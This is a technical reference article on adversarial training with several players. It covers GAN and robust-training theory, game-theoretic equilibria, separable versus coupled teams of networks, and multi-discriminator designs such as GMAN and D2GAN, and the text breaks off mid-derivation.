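# Adversarial training with more than two players

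## Adversarial training with two players

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model against an opponent, either another learner or an attack procedure, designed to make it fail. In the original two-player form, a network that generates images faces a network that detects fakes, or a classifier faces an attacker that alters its inputs. Researchers have since added panels of discriminators, groups of generators, players with their own objectives, and populations of adversaries. The mathematics of the two-player contest is about a century old and unusually favourable, and much of the difficulty in the larger versions arises because parts of it no longer apply.

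Two lines of research are called adversarial training. One trains models that generate data, and the other trains classifiers and robot controllers to withstand the worst disturbance an opponent can find.

### Generators and discriminators

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data rather than from $G$. The two compete over a single quantity:

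$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D), \qquad V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first average is over real samples, whose distribution is $p_{\text{data}}$, and the second is over the noise, whose distribution is $p_z$. The discriminator raises $V$ by giving real samples high probabilities and generated samples low ones. The generator lowers $V$ by making samples that the discriminator rates as real.

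Suppose that the discriminator is perfect, meaning that for each generator it reaches the highest possible $V$. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. At any point $x$ the discriminator's contribution to $V$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and elementary calculus puts the maximum at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this back into $V$ leaves a function of the generator alone:

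$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. So against a perfect discriminator, the generator minimises this divergence, and the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for every input.

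That proof concerns arbitrary distributions, and from the start GANs were trained in ways that depart slightly from the theory people cite for them. Training the discriminator to its optimum at every round takes too much computation, and on a finite dataset it leads to overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated a few discriminator steps with one generator step, and used only one discriminator step in their experiments. They also changed the generator's objective. Early in training the fakes are easy to spot, so $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. They had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which keeps the same fixed point but means the two players' payoffs no longer cancel exactly.

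### Training against the worst case

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such attacks as a min-max problem too:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

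Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $x$ for an image with label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $S$ for the set of perturbations the attacker can use, typically those that change each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The attacker has no weights of its own. It is a search procedure that starts afresh on every image. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves the perturbation back into $S$ whenever a step takes it outside.

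If the search finds the true maximum, a low loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation can raise the loss further. Gradient search only finds a lower bound on that maximum, so it may miss a more damaging perturbation. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) but only 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The networks needed far more capacity than is needed to classify unperturbed images accurately.

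*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to control. A robot policy learned in a simulator often fails elsewhere because the friction or the masses differ. These differences act on the robot like extra forces, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to apply forces, for instance to a walker's feet, and gave it the negative of the robot's reward. The robot's policy (the "protagonist") and the adversary take turns training, each while the other is frozen. On four simulated bodies, across 50 training runs each, the protagonists earned more reward on average than policies trained without an adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. On a fifth and easier task, balancing a pendulum, the two methods performed about equally. The designer has to choose the adversary's strength, because very large forces make learning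 unstable and a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, survey a field that now includes attacks on the robot's observations as well as on the physics around it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) keeps the strictly opposed rewards of Pinto and colleagues. *Keep on Going* (2025), which studies humanoid robots, instead gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures. It argues that an attacker trained with strictly opposed rewards may not keep improving, and that the robot then overfits to weak attacks.

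### What game theory gives two players

A zero-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins a point from Odd, and if they differ, Odd wins a point from Even. Even's payoffs are:

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
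|---|---|---|
| **Even plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy is one definite action, here heads or tails. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as heads 70% of the time. For a GAN, a pure strategy is one particular network and a mixed strategy is a distribution over networks. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because whatever the two players choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other side of the coin.

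If the players move in turn and the second player sees the first one's coin, the second player wins. When Odd moves first, Even matches the coin and gets +1. This is the min-max value, the lowest payoff Odd can hold Even to when Even moves second. When Even moves first, Odd mismatches the coin and Even gets −1. This is the max-min value, the highest payoff Even can guarantee when Odd moves second. The duality gap is the min-max value minus the max-min value, which is 2 here. It measures how much a player can gain by moving second instead of first.

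Randomising removes the gap between the max-min and min-max values. Suppose Even plays heads with probability $p$, and Odd knows $p$ but not which side Even will play. Even's expected payoff is $2p-1$ if Odd plays heads and $1-2p$ if Odd plays tails, and Odd picks whichever is lower. Even's best choice is $p = ½$, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0. Odd can hold Even to 0 in the same way, so both values are 0. The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much an opponent trained against it can gain, which for Even's strategy is $|2p-1|$. If Even plays heads 70% of the time, Odd can always play tails and win an average of 0.4 points a game.

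John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, if the players can use mixed strategies. The game then has a single value, $v^*$, and every equilibrium attains it. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ are equilibria, so are $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$. Each player's equilibrium strategy can therefore be found separately, and the two will still form an equilibrium. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues stress this interchangeability for GANs in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*.

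The most valuable consequence for robustness is that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns at least $v^*$ on average against any opponent, including opponents who play badly or never appeared in training. A defender therefore does not need to predict which attacker it will face, as long as the attacker's options are among those in the game.

Computation is easy as well, at least for a game small enough to write down. If $M_{ij}$ is the payoff when the maximising player uses action $i$ and the opponent uses action $j$, the maximising player looks for probabilities $p_i$ and a number $v$ that solve

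$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It needs only one constraint for each pure reply, because the payoff against a mixed reply is an average of the payoffs against pure ones. In matching pennies the constraints are $2p - 1 \ge v$ and $1 - 2p \ge v$, and the solution is again $p = ½$ and $v = 0$.

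### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Mixing works because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Later versions of the theorem also cover players who choose from a continuum, but they require the payoff to be convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. A neural network's loss is neither convex nor concave in its weights. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a simple example of a game without these properties. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $\sin(x+y)$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. Whoever moves second can bring $x+y$ to any value, so the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, just like matching pennies, although its payoff is smooth.

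Jin and colleagues conclude that equilibrium is often the wrong target. The standard formulations of GANs and adversarial training are games in which one side moves first. In adversarial training, for example, someone fixes a classifier and then an attacker studies it. The first mover cares about the min-max value, and a strategy that attains it always exists under mild conditions (a continuous payoff and closed, bounded sets of choices). However, finding that strategy is NP-hard in general, and it does not bring the other benefits of von Neumann's theorem, such as a value that stays the same when the order of moves changes.

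A separate problem is that the game may have no equilibrium when the generator has finite capacity. If the generator can match the data, as Goodfellow and colleagues' optimum requires, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every input the same score. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied generators that cannot match the data. In one of their examples, the data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. The best discriminator against such a generator rates outlying points as real, because real data reach further out. The generator can then gain by shifting its whole output outwards, but the discriminator then has to change too, so no pair of strategies is stable. When the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, Farnia and Ozdaglar show that equilibria exist for two versions of the game.

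They also tested trained networks, using three standard kinds of GAN on two image datasets. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and continued training the generator alone. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator should have been unable to lower its loss, but in all six cases its loss fell quickly and its images deteriorated. The images had been good before the discriminator was frozen, so a GAN can evidently be useful while far from a Nash equilibrium. This makes it hard to infer a GAN's quality from equilibrium theory.

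Oliehoek and colleagues recover the theorem by observing that computers store weights as floating-point numbers, so only finitely many networks exist for a given design. The game is therefore finite and has a mixed equilibrium. It has far too many pure strategies for a linear program over all of them, but small mixtures of networks can approximate the equilibrium. Exploitability is also impractical to compute exactly, because no one can compute the best possible opponent of a large network. Researchers instead train an opponent and report how much it gains. A large gain exposes a weakness in the network, but a small one may only mean that the opponent trained badly.

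### Gradient play and mode collapse

The usual training method is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly takes a gradient step on its own objective. For a zero-sum payoff $f(x,y)$, with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t, y_t)$$

In practice the players often take turns, and one may take several steps for each step of the other. Because a gradient describes only the area near the current point, such training can usually guarantee at most a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by a small change. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a true one. Training may also never converge, because the joint update need not follow the gradient of any single function and can end in a cycle.

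The best-known symptom in GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator fails to cover whole regions of the data it should imitate. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. A collapsed generator is not optimal in the original theory, since its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the data is well above zero. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to the loss function. When one boundary separates all real samples from all fakes, the classic loss only pushes the fakes just across that boundary and doesn't make them spread out. A "relativistic" loss instead compares each fake with a real sample. On a test set with 1,000 distinct modes, a GAN with the classic loss covered 693 of them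 and one with the relativistic loss covered all 1,000. Both runs penalized steep discriminator gradients at real and generated images. With the penalty on real images only, training diverged under either loss.

Repairs of this kind have revived interest in GANs, but GANs have not regained their old position. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small denoising steps, overtook them as image generators. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability. Image generators are usually compared by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On the ImageNet benchmark, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reached an FID of 2.18 with a single-step GAN, against 1.35 for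 the best diffusion model in their comparison, which takes 250 steps. Other methods can now also generate images in a single step. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 without a GAN, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports a still lower figure. Such small differences call for some caution, because *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found visible distortions in images from models with low FID. Adversarial losses are also used within diffusion systems. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, describe their use in training the decoder that renders pixels and in compressing many-step models into fast ones, and also use them to restore fine detail to a finished model. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, used a single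 adversarial loss to turn two large text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators, which had better FID than the many-step originals.

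## When an added network is an added player

Researchers apply the words "multi-agent" and "multi-player" to almost any adversarial training that involves more than two networks. Many of these systems are still two-player games, and von Neumann's theorem covers them as well as it covers an ordinary GAN. Whether an extra network adds a player depends on the payoffs. At least five arrangements go by the same names:

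- Several networks can make up one player's mixed strategy. In the version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, a generator picked at random makes each sample. The discriminator still has one opponent, which happens to occupy several networks.
- A group can have separable payoffs, meaning that its payoff is a sum of terms, each involving only one member and the group's opponent. A panel of discriminators is the usual example, if the generator trains on their average score.
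- A team can have members whose choices interact, so that a good choice for one member depends on what its teammates do.
- Players can have aims of their own, as when two generators compete for the same discriminator's approval. Their payoffs then need not add up to zero.
- A learner can face a population of separately trained opponents and meet one of them in each round.

The two-player theory still covers games with mixed strategies or separable groups, and mostly covers populations, but it does not cover games in which teammates interact or aims conflict.

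### The separability test

Suppose that $N$ discriminators judge one generator, and that the generator minimises the average of their scores. With $V$ as the usual GAN objective, the panel's payoff is

$$U(G, D_1, \dots, D_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(G, D_i)$$

For a fixed generator, changing $D_i$ alters only one term of the sum. The maximum of the sum is therefore the sum of the separate maxima:

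$$\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{D_i} V(G, D_i) = \max_{D} V(G, D)$$

The left-hand side is the most the panel can achieve when all $N$ networks are chosen jointly. The middle expression is what it achieves when each discriminator maximizes its own score. The two are equal, so the members' individual best responses together form the group's best response. The last step assumes that all the discriminators have the same design and training data, in which case the generator faces exactly the function $C(G)$ that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for a single perfect discriminator. If the designs differ, the last step fails but the first still holds, and the panel acts as one player whose move is a list of $N$ networks.

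Randomising doesn't change this. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated, so the members would gain nothing from a shared random signal. We can treat the panel as a single player with mixed strategies, and if the game is finite, it has a single value. One small difference is that the theorem fixes only the panel's total payoff. Gupta, in *Multi-Player Generative Adversarial Networks*, points out that in separable zero-sum games with many players, an individual player's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another.

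Game theorists knew this structure before GANs existed. Sela (1999), in *Fictitious play in 'one-against-all' multi-player games*, studied a player who must use the same strategy in $n$ separate two-person games. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly best-responds to the opponents' past choices. If all the games are zero-sum, this process approaches the set of equilibria.

A product of two members' choices is enough to break the result. Hold the opponent fixed and let two teammates choose $a_1$ and $a_2$, each either 0 or 1, with the shared payoff

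$$U = 3a_1a_2 - a_1 - a_2$$

The team gets 1 if both choose 1, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if they differ. When both choose 0, each is making its best response, because switching alone would lower the payoff to −1, but the team's best response is for both to choose 1. Shared randomness now matters too, because the team's expected payoff is −¼ if the teammates toss separate fair coins and ½ if they both follow a single coin.

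The example also suggests a practical test, which is to change what one member does and see whether the effect on the group's payoff depends on what the other members are doing. Here, moving $a_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the team's payoff by 1 point if $a_2 = 0$ and raises it by 2 points if $a_2 = 1$. In a separable group, the two changes would be the same.

It's easy to confuse separable payoffs with a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of its two-player games with others. Some of those two-player games may be between teammates. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, study games where one team, with mixed strategies $x_i$, minimises and the other, with mixed strategies $y_j$, maximises

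$$U(x,y) = -\sum_{i<i'} x_i A^{i,i'} x_{i'} - \sum_{i,j} x_i A^{i,j} y_j$$

The matrices $A$ hold the payoffs of the two-player games. The maximising team passes the test because no term contains two of the $y$ players. Hollender and colleagues call its members "independent adversaries". The minimising team fails because the first sum contains products of its members' strategies.

If such a team could coordinate perfectly, the game would have two players again. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes this reduction for games with several moves by replacing each team with a coordinator that acts for every member. The coordinator has imperfect recall, meaning that when it acts for one member, it cannot use what only another member has seen. Networks that train separately and share no random signal have no such coordinator.

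### Which designs pass

The algebra shows that averaged discriminators pass the test, but passing doesn't guarantee good training. We can use the test to count the sides in a game, but not to decide which data to give each discriminator. Gupta tried two versions of an averaged panel with the same form of payoff. The generator suffered severe mode collapse when each discriminator saw real images from only one class, but training was quite robust to mode collapse when he assigned the images at random.

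A sampled mixture of generators passes as well. If the system uses generator $G_i$ with a fixed probability $w_i$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G_i(z)))]$$

with one term for each generator. An awkward consequence follows. Against a frozen discriminator, generators of the same design all have the same best response, which is to produce whatever that discriminator rates as most real. Nothing in the objective rewards them for differing from one another. Any pressure to spread out comes from the discriminator, which keeps adjusting to the mixture as a whole.

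The answer changes if a separate learner controls the probabilities. In an example from Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, the data form two clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with unequal shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. One generator chooses a location $\theta$. The other chooses the probability $p$ that a sample keeps its sign instead of being flipped to the other side of zero. One discriminator, with weights $v$, compares the averages of real and generated samples, and the other, with weights $w$, compares their squares. The objective simplifies to

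$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,v^\top\mu - (2p-1)\,v^\top\theta + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i^2 - \theta_i^2)$$

The discriminators' weights $v$ and $w$ appear in separate terms, so the discriminators are a separable group. The generators in the same game are coupled, because their choices $p$ and $\theta$ multiply each other. Both $\theta = \mu$ with $p = \pi_1$ and $\theta = -\mu$ with $p = \pi_2$ reproduce the data, but switching between these solutions requires both generators to change their choices.

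Two attackers who succeed only if they pick the same target fail the test more clearly. Their payoff for each target contains the product of two indicators, one for each attacker choosing it. Neither can tell whether a target is worth attacking without knowing the other's choice, and if they randomise independently, they will often pick different targets. Kalogiannis and colleagues build a similar coordination problem into matching pennies by giving each side two players. A side is penalised if its players disagree while the other side's players agree.

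Robot control adds a complication because the players' actions also determine what happens next. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) considers games that unfold over many steps. For one central player facing several others, the paper's conditions imply that payoffs stay separable only if the central player alone influences the next state. Two adversaries pushing on the same walking robot violate this condition because the robot's next position depends on both pushes. Their choices can therefore interact even if the designer simply adds their rewards together.

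Players with their own aims can be treated as a single player in some games if those aims align with the group's. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) gives a condition under which, whenever a member changes its action, the change in its own payoff is a fixed positive multiple of the change in the team's. The members' payoffs can still differ in size. In a zero-sum game that meets this condition, the equilibrium the paper defines coincides with that of a two-player game in which the team is a single player.

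A population of opponents that the learner meets one at a time passes the test if the trainer draws opponent $j$ with a fixed probability $q_j$. The learner's expected payoff is then a sum with one term per opponent, just as if it faced a single opponent playing a mixed strategy. However, the minimax guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses the probabilities to do the most harm. If the trainer fixes them, for instance by drawing every opponent equally often, the learner trains for an average opponent, which may be much weaker than the worst one.

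### If training finds only local optima

All of this assumes that players reach their best responses. Real networks usually don't, because gradient training finds local optima. For example, a second averaged discriminator of the same design can help in practice, even though the algebra implies it would be useless. One might conclude that the distinction between an added network and an added player doesn't matter.

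Adding a discriminator can help because two networks that start from different weights may reach different solutions. In *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016) train a generator against several discriminators, each of which maximises its own score without cooperating. In one version, the generator faces only the highest-scoring discriminator. They observe that, for a fixed generator, this is equivalent to training one discriminator from $N$ random starting points in parallel and keeping the best. They also expect averaging the discriminators' feedback to make it less noisy while the discriminators are still poor. However, they caution that once the generator is learning too, the extra discriminators change how it develops, so there is no guarantee that the best of $N$ will always beat a discriminator trained alone.

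These gains come from a better search for a strong discriminator. Adding discriminators brings the generator's opponent closer to the optimal one it was meant to face, which a better optimiser could in principle achieve with a single discriminator. Durugkar and colleagues also prove that, for a given generator, if the scores are combined continuously into a value between the lowest and the highest, some single discriminator would produce the same result, though the chosen architecture may not be able to represent that discriminator.

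A team whose choices interact can fall short even with perfect search. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, both teammates can be at their exact best responses, with no local optima anywhere, and the team still gets 0 when it could get 1. The distinction between separable and coupled teams is therefore useful even when training is imperfect. Training each member better closes the gap to the group's best response if the group is separable, but it may not if the team is coupled, because the members may need to change together or share a random signal.

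### Sorting by the number of networks

The literature mostly sorts these designs differently. *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021) surveys GAN variants that draw on game theory and divides them into three categories: modified game models, modified architectures and modified learning methods. It then splits the architectures into five groups by counting networks: several generators with one discriminator, one generator with several discriminators, several of both, one of each plus a classifier, and one of each plus a reinforcement-learning agent. The journal version (Mohebbi Moghaddam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2023) keeps the three categories.

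That is a convenient index if you want to know what to build. It's a poor guide to which theory applies, as some of the survey's own entries show:

| Design | What it adds | Place in the survey | Classified by payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2GAN | Two discriminators, one rewarding real samples and one rewarding fakes | One generator, several discriminators | Separable group |
| DDL-GAN | Several discriminators and a term for how much they differ | One generator, several discriminators | Team whose choices interact |
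| MGAN | Several generators and a classifier that guesses which of them made a sample | Several generators, one discriminator | Team whose choices interact |
| Message-passing GAN | Two generators that compete for the discriminator's score and also guide each other | Several generators, one discriminator | Players with aims of their own |
| MIX+GAN | Weighted mixtures of generators and of discriminators | Several of both | One mixed strategy on each side |
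| FedGAN | Copies of a GAN on separate data sources, averaged periodically | Several of both | Two-player GAN trained in parallel |
| Fictitious GAN | Stored past versions of both networks | Learning methods | One mixed strategy on each side, built up over time |

MIX+GAN and Fictitious GAN are closely related, but the survey puts them in different categories because MIX+GAN trains its networks side by side and Fictitious GAN collects them over time. The survey describes D2GAN as a three-player game, although each discriminator's term involves only itself and the generator. DDL-GAN has the same number of networks, but it couples its discriminators, because a measure of how much they differ has to depend on more than one of them. According to the survey, several discriminators may converge to a single one. The algebra gives the same result for identical discriminators with averaged scores,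 because they all have the same best response.

The naming problem persists in recent work. *Adaptive Multi-Discriminator WGAN Framework for Resource-Constrained Internet of Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls each discriminator a player in a game over how many training epochs each side should get. But its formulas contain only two payoffs, one for the discriminators together and one for the generators, so the game has two players however many discriminators there are. It is general-sum because each side's payoff subtracts its own costs and the interference from the other side.

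A GAN can also be described as a game with more players than networks. In *Connecting GANs, mean-field games, and optimal transport*, Cao, Guo and Laurière (2021) rewrite an ordinary GAN, with one generator and one discriminator, as a cooperative game of $N$ players against $M$ adversaries. Each noise input is a player, each real sample is an adversary, and a central controller makes all the players use the same strategy, which is the generator's weights. With a finite dataset, the best the controller can do is match the distribution of the training samples.

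## One generator judged by several discriminators

If several perfect discriminators share a design and see the same data, averaging their scores gives the generator the same feedback as using just one. Real discriminators make different mistakes, so training a generator against several of them requires choosing how to combine their scores. Durugkar and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in their Generative Multi-Adversarial Network (GMAN). Most later designs try instead to make the discriminators differ in useful ways, and this approach is now common in speech and audio generation.

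### Combining the scores

In GMAN, each discriminator $D_i$ maximises its own score $V_i = V(D_i, G)$, where $V$ is the usual GAN objective. The generator minimises an aggregate of these scores, $F(V_1, \dots, V_N)$. The scores are never positive, because they are sums of average log-probabilities. A discriminator that separates real from fake almost perfectly scores close to 0, and one that outputs ½ for everything scores $-\log 4$, or about −1.39.

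The aggregate can be the maximum, so that the generator trains only against whichever discriminator is doing best, or it can be the mean. A softmax-weighted mean covers both, and everything in between:

$$F_\lambda = \sum_i w_i V_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}}, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Suppose that one discriminator is sharp, with $V = -0.2$, and another does no better than guessing, with $V = -1.4$. The parameter $\lambda$ then has this effect:

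| $\lambda$ | Weight on −0.2 | Weight on −1.4 | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.23 |
| No limit (the maximum) | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |

The argument for the mean is that it helps keep the generator's gradient from vanishing. A discriminator's output $D$ is usually the sigmoid of a raw score, and the derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the raw score is $-D$. A discriminator that gives an image a near-zero probability of being real therefore gives the generator almost no gradient, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues changed the generator's loss. Under the mean, the generator's gradient is the average of the gradients from all the discriminators, so it vanishes only if they all give the image a near-zero probability. Suppose the sharp discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.01 and the lenient one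 gives it 0.30. Under the maximum, the gradient scales with 0.01. Under the mean, it scales with about 0.155, if the two raw scores respond similarly to changes in the image. Durugkar and colleagues could therefore train their generators on the original $\log(1-D)$ loss.

They also argue that the maximum can be too harsh even when some gradient remains. A rejection indicates where the generator should produce fewer samples but not where it should produce more, so the probability removed from one region may move to another that is just as bad. A lenient discriminator accepts some early attempts, which gives the generator something to move towards. However, a discriminator may be lenient only because it is poor at telling real samples from generated ones, and then its gradient need not point anywhere useful.

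The best $\lambda$ probably changes during training, so one version, GMAN\*, lets the generator adjust it. The generator minimises $F_\lambda - c\lambda$, where $c$ is a small constant such as 0.001. Without the second term it would always choose the mean, which is the easiest opponent. $F_\lambda$ rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the scores, so raising $\lambda$ reduces the generator's loss only when that variance is below $c$. This happens when the discriminators nearly agree or when one of them already has almost all the weight. In the example above, the variance at $\lambda = 0$ is 0.36, so the generator would stay with the mean. On handwritten digits, the generator at first lowered $\lambda$ and then gradually raised it.

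*HMAMP* (2024), which designs antimicrobial peptides, combines the generator's losses $\ell_j$ against each discriminator by minimising $-\sum_j \log(\eta - \ell_j)$, where $\eta$ is an upper bound on the losses. This weights each discriminator's gradient by $1/(\eta - \ell_j)$, so the generator concentrates on the discriminators it is fooling least. The effect is similar to a softmax with a positive $\lambda$, but no discriminator ever drops out completely.

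### What the GMAN experiments showed

Durugkar and colleagues trained generators against two or five discriminators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. To keep the discriminators from becoming copies of each other, they varied the number of filters and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training), and gave each discriminator a different part of every batch. On MNIST, the generator's objective settled in about half as many iterations with five discriminators as with one, and it varied less between runs. Recognisable digits also appeared about one pass through the data earlier. However, these comparisons are in iterations, each of which updates every discriminator.

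To compare the finished generators, they devised the generative multi-adversarial metric, or GMAM. It takes two trained systems, $a$ and $b$, and tests each generator against the other system's discriminators as well as its own. Write $F^a(G_b)$ for the aggregate score of $a$'s discriminators against $b$'s generator. Then

$$\text{GMAM} = \log\left( \frac{F^a(G_b)}{F^a(G_a)} \Big/ \frac{F^b(G_a)}{F^b(G_b)} \right)$$

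The result is positive if $b$'s generator does better against both panels and negative if $a$'s does. If the panels disagree, it settles nothing. Each system's total is the sum of its results against all the others in the comparison:

| System | MNIST, four systems | MNIST, six systems | CIFAR-10, two discriminators | CIFAR-10, five discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAN\* | 0.127 | 0.184 | −0.055 | 0.122 |
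| Softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | – | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Mean | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| Maximum | −0.034 | −0.091 | – | – |
| One discriminator, original loss | – | 0.030 | – | – |
| One discriminator, modified loss | −0.122 | −0.213 | −0.167 | −0.313 |

The main result, a four-system comparison on MNIST, seems to favour several discriminators over one. But only the three wins by GMAN\* were larger than their standard deviations. The mean beat the single discriminator by 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.027. (The pairwise results add up to slightly different totals from the printed ones, 0.137 instead of 0.127 for GMAN\*, but the order is the same.) In the six-system comparison, an ordinary GAN with one discriminator and the original loss ranked above both the mean and the maximum, so much of the panels' apparent advantage on MNIST may reflect how poorly the modified loss performed.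 On CIFAR-10 the mean came first, and GMAN\* fell to third of four when it had only two discriminators.

GMAM is a questionable measure. It relies on the discriminators that the systems happened to produce, and it combines each system's discriminator scores by the rule used to train that system, such as taking the maximum. A system's total also depends on which rivals are in the comparison, and a high total doesn't mean that the images look good. For CIFAR-10 there is also an Inception Score, which is higher when a pretrained classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. With five discriminators, the three GMAN versions scored between 5.96 and 6.00, against 5.74 for the single discriminator with the modified loss. With two, GMAN\* scored only 5.54. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.2, so five discriminators probably helped a little on this dataset.

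Durugkar and colleagues tried to strengthen the discriminator with boosting, a standard way to combine weak classifiers into a strong one, but got poor images. They suggest that the boosted discriminator may have been too strong for the generator to learn from. They also state that GMAN resists mode collapse, because a generator that always produces the same image may fool one discriminator but not the rest. This is plausible if the discriminators differ, but the paper includes no test that counts the modes a generator covers.

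### Two discriminators with different jobs

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets*, made mode coverage the purpose of the design. Their D2GAN has one discriminator, $D_1$, that gives high scores to real samples and another, $D_2$, that gives high scores to generated ones. Both output positive numbers of any size instead of probabilities. The objective, which the discriminators maximise and the generator minimises, is

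$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D_1(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_g}[D_1(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[D_2(x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log D_2(x)]$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. At any point $x$, the terms containing $D_1$ are $\alpha\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D_1(x) - p_g(x)D_1(x)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $D_1^*(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$. In the same way, $D_2^*(x) = \beta\,p_g(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x)$. If both discriminators reach these optima, the generator is left with a constant plus

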